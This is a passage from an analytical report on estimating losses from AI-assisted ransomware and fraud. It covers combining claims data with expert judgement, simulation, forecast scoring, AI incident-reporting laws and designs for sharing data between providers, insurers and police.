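An expert's uncertainty should determine how much weight their estimate gets. A weight of 5,000 firm-years implies a 90% range of about 0.43% to 0.79%. An expert whose 90% range is wider, at 0.33% to 0.94%, should get a weight of about 1,700 firm-years.

The weight given to the claims should depend on how much insured firms might differ from uninsured ones. At full weight, the 323 claims give the rate a standard error of about 6%, which rises to about 18% at one-tenth weight. If the estimator thinks the rates for insured and uninsured firms could easily differ by 40%, the claims should count as only about six attacks, or one fiftieth of their full weight.

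The table shows the expected loss per firm for several combinations.

| Weight of the claims | Expert counts as 1,000 firm-years | 5,000 firm-years | 20,000 firm-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | $1,240 | $1,490 | $1,580 |
| One tenth | $940 | $1,120 | $1,370 |
| Full | $880 | $910 | $990 |

Whatever the weights, the answer falls between $870, using only the claims, and $1,610, using only the expert. The weights therefore matter less than whether both sources describe the right thing.

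In this example, the claims rate of 0.32% is below the expert's whole 90% range, and the estimator should find out why before combining the two. The expert may be counting attacks that cost too little to claim for, as a victim survey would. Multiplying such a rate by $269,000 would overstate the harm, because that average comes only from attacks that led to claims.

The claims data also include large companies, because Coalition insures firms of all sizes. Risk & Insurance reports that firms with revenue below $25 million claimed at a rate of 1.21%, with an average loss of $77,000 across all types of claim, compared with 1.54% and $116,000 for all customers. If ransomware claims differ by size in the same proportions, the rate for small firms is 0.25% and their average loss is about $179,000. Combining that rate with the expert's gives 0.37%, and the expected loss falls from $1,120 to about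 $660.

Giving the claims less weight would not have corrected this, because it would have moved the estimate towards the expert's, which is the wrong direction here. An estimator should adjust for known differences first, then use the weight to reflect uncertainty about unknown ones. The adjustment for firm size is uncertain too, because ransomware may make up a different share of small firms' claims. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rest of the example uses the unadjusted $269,000 as its central value, with a range wide enough to include $179,000.

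### Adding an effect of AI

The claims date from 2025, when some criminals already used AI, so the estimate for 2027 needs to account only for the change since then. The evidence on that change is mixed. *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't* (Hinton, 2026) reports that ransomware gangs' websites listed 7,366 victims in the year to March 2026, 3% fewer than the year before. Lauren Winchester of the insurer Travelers says that most gangs have not needed AI to find new ways in, because old methods still work (Hinton, 2026, *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In*).

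Other evidence suggests a large increase. Max Henderson, who leads incident response at the consultancy Kroll, told the same trade publication that every month of 2026 had brought more attacks than the last (Hinton (2026), in *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*). Kroll sells help to victims, so it has a financial interest in saying so. The number of incidents that Marsh's clients reported more than doubled between May and October, according to Claims Journal, but not all of them were ransomware. Coalition's own recent warning about AI deals with email compromise and payment fraud (Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*).

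The example assumes that AI multiplies the attack rate by 1.5, with a 90% range from 1.0 (no effect) to 2.25. These figures are judgements. Multiplying $1,120 by 1.5 gives $1,680, of which $560 comes from the assumed change in AI use since 2025. AI's total effect would be larger if it had already increased the 2025 losses.

The expert's 0.6% must also describe 2025 conditions. If the expert was already thinking of the stronger AI of 2027, multiplying by 1.5 counts part of the effect twice.

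### From one number to a range

The average loss is $269,000, but losses differ greatly between attacks. Among Coalition's customers who paid a ransom, the average payment was $355,000 and the median was $200,000. Total losses probably vary more than payments, because some victims contain the attack early. The example uses a lognormal distribution with a median of about $87,000 and an average of $269,000. Under this distribution, one attack in 20 costs more than $1 million, and one in 100 costs more than $2.9 million.

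A simulation combines this variation with the uncertainty about the inputs. For a group of 10,000 small firms, each run has five steps:

1. Draw an attack rate from the combined gamma distribution, which has a 90% range of 0.33% to 0.51%.
2. Draw an average loss from a distribution with a 90% range of $135,000 to $540,000, half to double the central value.
3. Draw an AI multiplier, usually between 1.0 and 2.25.
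4. Multiply the rate by the multiplier and the number of firms, then draw an actual number of attacks, which varies by chance.
5. Draw a loss for each attack and add up the losses.

One run might draw a rate of 0.45%, an average loss of $200,000 and a multiplier of 1.3. The expected number of attacks is then 58.5, but the simulated number might by chance be 54, with total losses of $9 million. After 10,000 runs, the computer sorts the totals, and the 500th and 9,500th are the ends of the 90% range.

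With these inputs, the expected loss per firm has a middle value of about $1,700 and a 90% range of roughly $730 to $3,800. That range covers only the uncertainty about the inputs, from the first three steps. With chance included, next year's total for the 10,000 firms would be roughly $6 million to $40 million, or $600 to $4,000 per firm. A single firm's loss depends mostly on chance. The firm has a more than 99% probability of losing nothing and a small probability of losing far more than $4,000.

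Researchers disagree about which loss distribution to use. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023) found that lognormal distributions fitted past losses best for all four types of incident it studied. But *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) concluded that the losses in Advisen, a large commercial database, are so heavy-tailed that they have no finite average. In a simulation with such a distribution, the average keeps rising as rarer and larger losses turn up. An estimate for small firms can avoid this by capping each loss at the most such a firm could plausibly lose. The cap matters much more in an estimate for large companies, where it could be billions of dollars.

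The inputs may also depend on one another. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on an expert workshop, notes that most current models assume independence without good reason, and that even ten inputs form 45 pairs. If AI helps gangs both attack more firms and extract more from each, high values of the two inputs will tend to occur together. A correlation of 0.5 between the AI multiplier and the average loss widens the range for the expected loss to about $620–$4,500.

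### Which data to buy next

A sensitivity analysis shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty. When the inputs are multiplied together and are independent, and each is roughly lognormal, there is a simple formula:

**share of uncertainty = [log(high end ÷ low end)]² ÷ the sum of this quantity over all inputs**

| Input | 90% range | Share of uncertainty | Expected loss per firm if this input were known |
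|---|---|---|---|
| Attack rate | 0.33% to 0.51% | 6% | $750 to $3,700 |
| AI multiplier | 1.0 to 2.25 | 24% | $810 to $3,400 |
| Average loss | $135,000 to $540,000 | 70% | $1,100 to $2,600 |

More evidence about the attack rate would hardly help, even though the choice between 0.32% and 0.6% may be the most obvious disagreement. The range for the rate assumes that the weights are right, but widening that range to 0.3% to 0.6% raises the rate's share of the uncertainty to only 16%. The average loss still contributes over 60%.

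The best data to buy are therefore ransomware claims from small firms, with the size of each loss. If the losses are lognormal, about 400 such claims would be enough to estimate the average loss per claim to within roughly 20% and narrow the range for the expected loss to about $1,000 to $2,700. Coalition's data for one year contain only about 323 ransomware claims from firms of all sizes, so the estimator would need claims from several years or several insurers.

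Other estimates may have no single factor that is clearly the most useful to measure more precisely. SaferAI ran a sensitivity analysis on its nine cyberattack models and found that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so learning the exact value of one would have left most of the range.

More data are worth buying only if they could change the decision. Suppose a security measure costs $200 per firm each year and halves ransomware losses. It pays for itself if the expected annual loss is above $400. The whole estimated range is above that, so the firm can buy the measure without more research. If the measure costs $1,000, it pays for itself only if the expected loss is above $2,000, which is inside the range, so better data could change the decision.

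### Predicting a later period

A model can fit old data well and still predict badly, so a fair test uses data that the estimator has not seen. The estimator writes down a forecast, the source that will be used to check it and the date of the check, and then waits. A quicker version, called a backtest, fits the model to earlier years and compares its predictions for the latest years with the recorded data.

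Coalition's figures allow a simple backtest. Its ransomware claim rate was flat between 2024 and 2025, while the average loss fell by 19%. A forecast that copied the 2024 values would have been right about the frequency and 23% too high on the loss. One that copied Chubb's average claim for small and medium-sized businesses, which Insurance Journal reported, would have been 51% too high. The *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) from At-Bay, another cyber insurer, found that At-Bay's claim frequency and severity both reached record highs in 2025. The same forecast could therefore be too high for one insurer's claims and too low for another's, so the estimator must name the source in advance.

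The forecast must also be of something that somebody counts. Nobody publishes the ransomware losses of all small firms, but Coalition will probably publish its claim rate and average loss for 2026, and the estimator can use the same method to predict those. Testing the rate and the loss separately is better than testing only their product, because an error in one could hide an opposite error in the other.

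Even a successful forecast would not confirm the AI multiplier, because claims can also rise for other reasons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that trials with recruited participants may become the only way to measure uplift.

### Scoring the forecasts

The simplest test checks calibration. Of twenty 90% ranges, about 18 should contain the outcome. If only 14 do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because well-calibrated ranges would do that badly only about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, which isn't true of twenty forecasts for different industries in the same year, since one wave of attacks could make them all wrong in the same direction.

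Counting alone rewards vagueness, because a range from zero to a trillion dollars will always contain the outcome. Statisticians therefore also use scores that reward precision, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

**CRPS = average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome − half the average distance between two of its draws**

Lower scores are better. Suppose the outcome is 450 claims. A forecast of exactly 400 scores 50, the size of its error. A forecast that gives equal chances to 300, 400 and 500 scores about 39, because it includes a margin for error. A forecast that gives equal chances to 100, 400 and 700 scores 83, because its range is too wide.

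The same score can show whether combining data with judgement beats using experts alone. The next table applies it to forecasts of the number of attacks on 10,000 small firms in a year, before any AI effect. Each forecast allows for chance as well as uncertainty about the rate. The claims have one-tenth weight.

| Forecast | Expected attacks | Score if 30 happen | Score if 45 happen | Score if 60 happen |
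|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims alone | 32 | 2 | 9 | 23 |
| Expert alone | 60 | 22 | 9 | 3 |
| Claims and expert combined | 42 | 7 | 3 | 14 |

Each forecast does best in one column, so a single year can't show which method is best. The main argument for combining is that the combined forecast is never the worst. But if the claims describe the wrong firms, the expert's forecast alone will keep doing best, and the estimator should give the claims less weight.

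### Published tests

Researchers have tested some models of cyber incidents in this way, but not models of AI misuse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says that AI risk modelling has no equivalent of the flood records that insurers can use to check a model of flood risk.

*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) tested a forecast of the number of cyberattacks. In its model, each attack or newly published software flaw temporarily makes further attacks more likely, so attacks cluster. The researchers used data up to 2021 from Hackmageddon, a public list of notable attacks, to simulate the following year 10,000 times. They then compared the results with the 2,649 attacks listed for 2022 and judged that the simulated distributions captured the pattern of attacks.

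The test was fairly easy. The model's long-run average implies about 2,540 attacks a year, close to the 2,528 listed in 2021, and repeating the 2021 count would have been only 5% below the actual 2,649. Repeating the previous year's count would have been 27% too low for 2019 and 23% too low for 2020, so those years would have been harder tests. Accounting for clustering may still have helped set the width of the predicted range. If attacks were independent, the count would usually fall within about 83 of 2,540, and 2,649 is outside that range.

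In *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test, which was whether sorting incidents into types improves forecasts of the size of losses. They fitted models to five years of Advisen losses at a time, predicted the distribution of losses for the following year, and scored the predictions with versions of CRPS. They compared each of seven classifications with a model that had no types and one that assigned types at random.

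Most of the classifications did no better than using none. Only one beat the model without types under all four versions of the main score, and the evidence for it was weak. With seven classifications tested, one success that weak could be luck. Malavasi and colleagues recommend using types to predict how often incidents happen, but not how much they cost.

This is a warning for the ransomware estimate, which relies on an average for one type of incident. The warning isn't decisive, because Coalition's average loss for ransomware is about ten times its average for email compromise, and it would be strange to ignore a gap that large. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* also found significant differences in losses between types, but it tested how well its model described past data. Together, the two results suggest that incident type can help explain past losses without improving forecasts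 of new ones. An estimator with access to individual claims should check this before paying for a more detailed breakdown.

Late reports can make a good forecast look wrong. If only 80% of a year's claims have arrived by the scoring date, an accurate forecast will look 25% too high. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) estimated how many data breaches had happened but not yet been reported, and compared its 95% ranges with the counts observed later. The estimates were close for the first months and slightly off for later ones. An estimator can correct for unreported incidents in this way to score a forecast early, then score it again when the reports are nearly complete.

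None of these studies compared a model with experts' forecasts of the same outcomes. That comparison would be easy to start now. Before Coalition and other insurers publish their 2026 figures, a panel of experts could forecast the claim rates and average losses. A model could forecast them from the 2025 data alone, and again from that data combined with the panel's forecasts.

### Checklist of errors

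| Error | Sign of it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Double counting | The same victim or supplier appears in two sources, or the parts add up to more than a broader total | Match the records, or use one source for each kind of loss |
| Mismatched populations | The rate or average changes a lot when split by company size, country or industry | Adjust for the known differences before choosing weights |
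| Mismatched events | The frequency comes from a survey that includes minor attacks, but the severity comes from claims | Use one definition, with the same minimum loss, for both |
| AI effect already in the baseline | The baseline comes from years when criminals used AI, or the expert had future AI in mind | State the baseline year and add only the change since then |
| Missing denominator | Claims rise while the number of policies rises faster, as in the US in 2025 | Divide by the average number of policies in force |
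| Median used as an average | A few cases make up most of the total | Use the average, and check how it changes without the largest case |
| Incomplete recent data | The latest period looks unusually quiet, and its total rises with each update | Correct for late reports, or compare periods at the same age |
| Ranges too narrow | More than one outcome in ten falls outside the 90% ranges | Widen the inputs and check whether their errors are related |
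| Testing on familiar data | The model fits the past very well but does no better than repeating last year's figure | Fix the model and its weights before looking at the test period |

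## Data that is not shared, and ways to share it

Several insurers already hold claims data that would narrow the ransomware estimate. Much of the other evidence an estimator needs also exists, but it is spread across organisations that rarely share records.

In a hypothetical fraud, a criminal uses an AI model on March 3 to write emails in the style of a company's supplier. On March 17, a clerk at the company pays a forged invoice for $140,000. A week later, the company discovers the fraud and tells its bank, its insurer and the police. The bank recovers $40,000, and the insurer pays $90,000 after a $10,000 deductible.

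| Holder | Content of its record | Amount | Reference | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Requests for emails in a supplier's style | None | Account number | Whether anyone sent the emails or paid |
| Company | The emails, the invoice and the payment | $140,000 | Invoice number | Whether AI wrote the emails |
| Bank | The transfer and the account that received it | $100,000 after recovery | Payment reference | How the criminal deceived the clerk |
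| Insurer | A claim for funds transfer fraud | $90,000 | Claim number | Whether AI played a part |
| Police | The company's complaint | $140,000 | Complaint number | How much the bank later recovered |

No reference appears in all five records, and the amounts and dates don't match. If the company gave the bank's payment reference to its insurer and the police, an analyst could connect four of the records. To connect the AI provider's record, the analyst would need something else, such as the text of the emails or the web address the criminal used. The provider may have deleted the conversation by then. If the criminal ran an open-weight model, no provider has a record.

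The probability that misuse succeeds is hard to estimate without linking records of misuse to records of the harm it caused. Suppose a provider finds 5,000 forged-invoice campaigns in its logs and an insurer has 100 claims for forged invoices. Dividing the claims by the campaigns gives a success rate of 2%, but the claims may all come from other campaigns.

### What holds sharing back

Privacy is a serious obstacle to sharing data because most activity that looks suspicious is innocent. In the earlier classifier example, only 6% of flagged accounts belonged to criminals, so a provider that passed the whole list to banks would mostly expose people who had done nothing wrong. Data protection laws also restrict when a company may share personal data.

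Companies worry that customers who sue after a breach will use the company's own account of what went wrong, so lawyers often direct the investigation and limit what investigators write down. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites a survey of cybersecurity leaders in the US, the UK and Ireland in which 71% said they might not report a breach. The main reasons were fear of reputational or financial harm (44%) and of a bad reaction from senior leadership (40%). Respondents said what they might do, so the survey doesn't show that 71% of breaches go unreported. Pain and Romanosky also find that companies hold back information from their own insurers because they worry about future prices and cover.

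Competition law limits what rivals can agree on. AI companies can warn one another about a criminal group, but a joint decision to refuse a customer could look like an illegal boycott. A law the US Congress passed in 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims and some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It covers threats to computer systems, so it may not protect sharing information about a scam that only deceives a person.

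Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Suppose two AI providers each have 1,000 criminal customers, and one detects 80% of them while the other detects 20%. If both publish their counts, the more careful company appears to have four times as much misuse. Publishing detection rates would correct this impression, but detailed rates would help attackers. A criminal who learned that a provider catches 90% of malware requests but only 10% of requests about moving through a network would know to use the model for the second task.

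### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York require reports from AI developers, while the pending US federal rule would require them from victims of cyberattacks.

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties. One requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) counts a system's failure to perform as the provider stated as a malfunction, even under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It draws no strict line between incidents and malfunctions, so misuse of a system that worked as designed could count if it caused or probably caused the harm. But this duty probably doesn't apply yet. The law firm Cobalt reports that 2026 amendments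 postponed the obligations for standalone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

The reporting duty on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models matters more for misuse, since criminals mostly use chatbots and coding agents. It took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can comply by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). They then have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

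Under the code, a company must report the harm if its model's involvement led to it "directly or indirectly", so a criminal's misuse can count even if the model did what its developer intended. The report must describe the harm, its victims and the model's role, as far as the company knows. Such a report would be closer to a joined record of the invented fraud than anything the other laws require.

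Still, a count of these reports would be a poor measure of how often incidents occur. A company may put several similar incidents in one report, and the code doesn't define how large a property loss must be to count as serious. The code also covers few companies. Its drafters assumed 5 to 15, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

California's law applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definitions in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) exclude most misuse. A single incident must generally involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass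 destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. (Other reportable incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.)

Suppose criminals use AI in 20,000 frauds that cost $100,000 each. The losses total $2 billion, but none of the frauds is reportable because the threshold applies to each incident separately. Even a single $2 billion fraud would not be reportable if people had directed the model throughout.

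The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on January 1, 2027. A total of zero would be weak evidence about misuse, because a year with thousands of AI-aided frauds could produce the same total. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the reporting form to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, but it doesn't require a field for losses.

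New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) uses the same definitions as California but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have good reason to believe it occurred. Reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which must publish yearly totals from 2028. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the act covers only models that companies develop or operate at least partly in New York. One incident could appear in both states' totals, and outsiders could not identify and remove the duplicate because the figures are anonymised.

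The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is designed to collect reports from victims. Once its final rule takes effect, covered organisations, such as power companies, will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the rule, and in July 2026 the agency still expected to finish it by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). The rule reached the White House on October 1 and was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

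CISA released a more detailed reporting form on November 9. Mascellino describes new questions about malware, social engineering, hacking and insiders, which use MITRE ATT&CK to classify what the attacker did. This should make attacks easier to compare. But a break-in by a person and the same break-in by an AI agent could produce identical ATT&CK entries, so the form would also need a question about AI.

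| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who sees it | Does misuse count if the model worked as designed? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Serious harm linked to the system | National authorities | Possibly, under the draft guidance | Probably postponed to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, advanced general-purpose models | Providers | Serious harm linked to the model | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities | Yes, under the code | In force |
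| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services, which can pass it to other government bodies | Only for some catastrophic events | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which can pass it to other government bodies | Only for some catastrophic events | In force from January 1, 2027 |
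| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations | A serious cyber incident or a ransom payment | CISA | Yes, and so do attacks without AI | Final rule pending |

The $140,000 fraud probably wouldn't trigger a report under any of these laws, unless an EU authority considered the loss serious and the provider learned of it. Ordinary fraud may make up much of the harm from AI misuse, and most of the data on it will have to come from voluntary sharing or new rules.

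### Voluntary channels

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 its member companies agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members could use this information to notice when one criminal group has accounts with several of them, which would reduce double counting. Outsiders don't receive the information, so they can't use it in an estimate.

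Many industries have groups that share information about cyber threats, such as FS-ISAC in finance. A bank that finds a malicious web address can warn the other members within minutes. These warnings help members block attacks, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many attacks occur or how much harm they do. A bank has no reason to report that it looked for an attack and found nothing, and the other members don't need to know how much money it lost.

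Insurers' data pools are more promising for estimates, because insurers know how many policies they have and what each claim cost. Several large insurers founded CyberAcuView in 2021 to combine their data on cyber claims. A pool contains more large losses than any one insurer's records, which helps in estimating heavy-tailed harms. But it has the same gaps as its members' records, including AI losses that they file under other names.

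Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. It includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the US and China did not. Alerts about single incidents could reveal new attack methods but would not show how common those methods are.

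Outside evaluators could check figures that a company won't publish in full. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

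An outside evaluator could read a random sample of conversations that the company's classifiers had not flagged, then publish the detection rate without releasing any of them. Its agreement with the company would need to cover usage records as well as models. Requiring the company to disclose how many redactions it had made would also help readers tell whether the published result was complete.

### Designs from aviation and banking

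US pilots can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before adding reports to its database. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. These protections give pilots a good reason to report near misses that would otherwise remain unknown. But reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports can't be used to measure how often mistakes happen.

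This design fits AI misuse only partly. The person most at fault is a criminal, who won't report anything, so the protection would have to cover the companies and employees whose safeguards failed. Some of this protection already exists. The EU code's recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and organisations that report voluntarily to CISA can have their information protected from disclosure. A confidential channel would be most useful for near misses in biology or attacks on infrastructure, where disasters are too rare to count.

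A trusted intermediary can produce better estimates of how often incidents occur. US airlines send flight data to a programme called ASIAS, in which MITRE, the nonprofit behind ATT&CK, combines the data so that airlines can compare themselves with the industry without seeing rivals' records. Banks share data on fraud and other operational losses in a similar way, through an association called ORX. Members submit their losses in a standard format and receive the anonymised, pooled data in return. Banks have a reason to take part because only those that contribute receive the data.

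An intermediary could also join the records of AI-aided fraud. Providers, insurers and the police would use the same secret key to turn each criminal's web address into a code, and the intermediary would look for matching codes. The intermediary should not have the key, because it could then encode likely addresses and check them against the codes it received. Suppose providers submit 2,000 addresses from banned accounts, insurers and police submit 10,000 from fraud reports, and 120 match, with total losses of $12 million. At least 120 frauds then involved both a banned account and a victim, with an average loss of $100,000, and at least 6% of the providers' addresses led to a reported loss.

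These would be minimums, since criminals change addresses and victims don't always report. The matches also wouldn't show how many of the frauds would have succeeded without AI. But they would connect AI use to money lost, which neither side can do alone.

Publishing only totals, as California plans to do, is the cheapest design and protects privacy best if each total combines data from many contributors. A total from only a few can reveal individual figures. If three insurers publish combined losses of $30 million, one that lost $5 million and knows that another lost $10 million can work out that the third lost $15 million. Statistical agencies often withhold such totals, but doing so here would leave the largest losses out of the published data. Analysts also can't divide an old total into new categories, as the confusion over NCMEC's single "Generative AI" checkbox showed. An intermediary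 should therefore keep the individual records, publish totals and let approved researchers run new calculations.

### The smallest useful dataset

Estimators could learn a lot if each organisation reported five fields every quarter for each kind of misuse. None of the fields would contain personal data.

| Field | Minimum content | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as one case, with old and new counts side by side for a year after any change | Mistaking a new category for a trend |
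| Denominator | Active accounts, policies in force or organisations covered | Mistaking a growing customer base for growing risk |
| Detection | The date of each change in method, and the estimated detection rate before and after | Mistaking better detection for more misuse |
| Outcome | Cases that harmed someone, the total loss before insurance and recoveries, and the largest single loss | Treating attempts as harm, or payouts as the whole loss |
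| AI's role | Confirmed, suspected, looked for but not found, or not looked for | Treating a lack of evidence as evidence that AI played no part |

Estimating total losses requires data from victims as well as insurers. Pain and Romanosky report that insurance pays close to 70% of incident costs for small and medium-sized policyholders, so payouts alone would leave out almost a third of those costs.

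Suppose an AI provider bans 300 accounts for fraud in one quarter and 450 in the next, an increase of 50%. Other data fields could lead to a very different interpretation of that increase.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 300 | 450 | +50% |
| Estimated detection rate | 50% | 60% | |
| Estimated fraud accounts | 600 | 750 | +25% |
| Active accounts | 10 million | 12 million | +20% |
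| Fraud accounts per million | 60 | 62.5 | +4% |

Total misuse rose by a quarter, while the rate per account hardly changed. An analyst who had only the number of bans could not have known either fact.

The field that records AI's role matters just as much in insurance claims. Suppose an insurer reviewing 200 fraud claims confirmed AI use in 30, suspected it in 20, found none in 50, and did not check the other 100. Counting only confirmed cases puts AI's share at 15%. If every suspected and unchecked case involved AI, the share would be 75%. Among the 100 claims the insurer checked, the share is 30% to 50%, but the insurer may have chosen those because they looked suspicious.

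Shared definitions would make figures from different countries comparable. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission wants its incident reporting to match the OECD's framework where possible. That framework covers AI incidents in general, so it would still need a separate category for deliberate misuse.

### Objections on cost and security

Companies have already objected that the proposed CIRCIA rule on cyber incident reporting would cover too many organisations, flood CISA with minor incidents and duplicate other requirements, according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has replied that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*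 (2026). Nobody can check this until the government publishes the rule. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, which could reduce duplication for AI developers.

Cost is a strong objection to detailed reports on every case, but an estimate needs only a sample. A random sample of 400 claims would measure the share involving AI to within about five percentage points. If checking each claim for AI cost an extra $2,000, the study would cost $800,000. Split among several large insurers, that is a modest price for an estimate nobody has now. A survey could cover small firms in place of routine reporting.

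Security is a harder problem, because a central database of victims' weaknesses would attract the attackers it describes. Companies also objected that CIRCIA would collect sensitive information from victims. Keeping the records where they are and sending only coded addresses or totals reduces this risk, as does deleting details of a company's defences, which an estimate of harm rarely needs. Waiting three months before publishing would make the figures less useful to attackers, but would also delay warnings of a surge like the one in autumn 2026. Urgent warnings can go through the existing sharing groups, which don't need complete counts.

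Some figures, such as a provider's detection rate for each hacking technique, should stay secret even after a delay. An evaluator with access to the records could check those rates and publish only the overall rate. Criminals would learn little from knowing that a provider catches 60% of fraud accounts, but an estimator could use that figure to adjust the number of bans for the accounts the provider missed.
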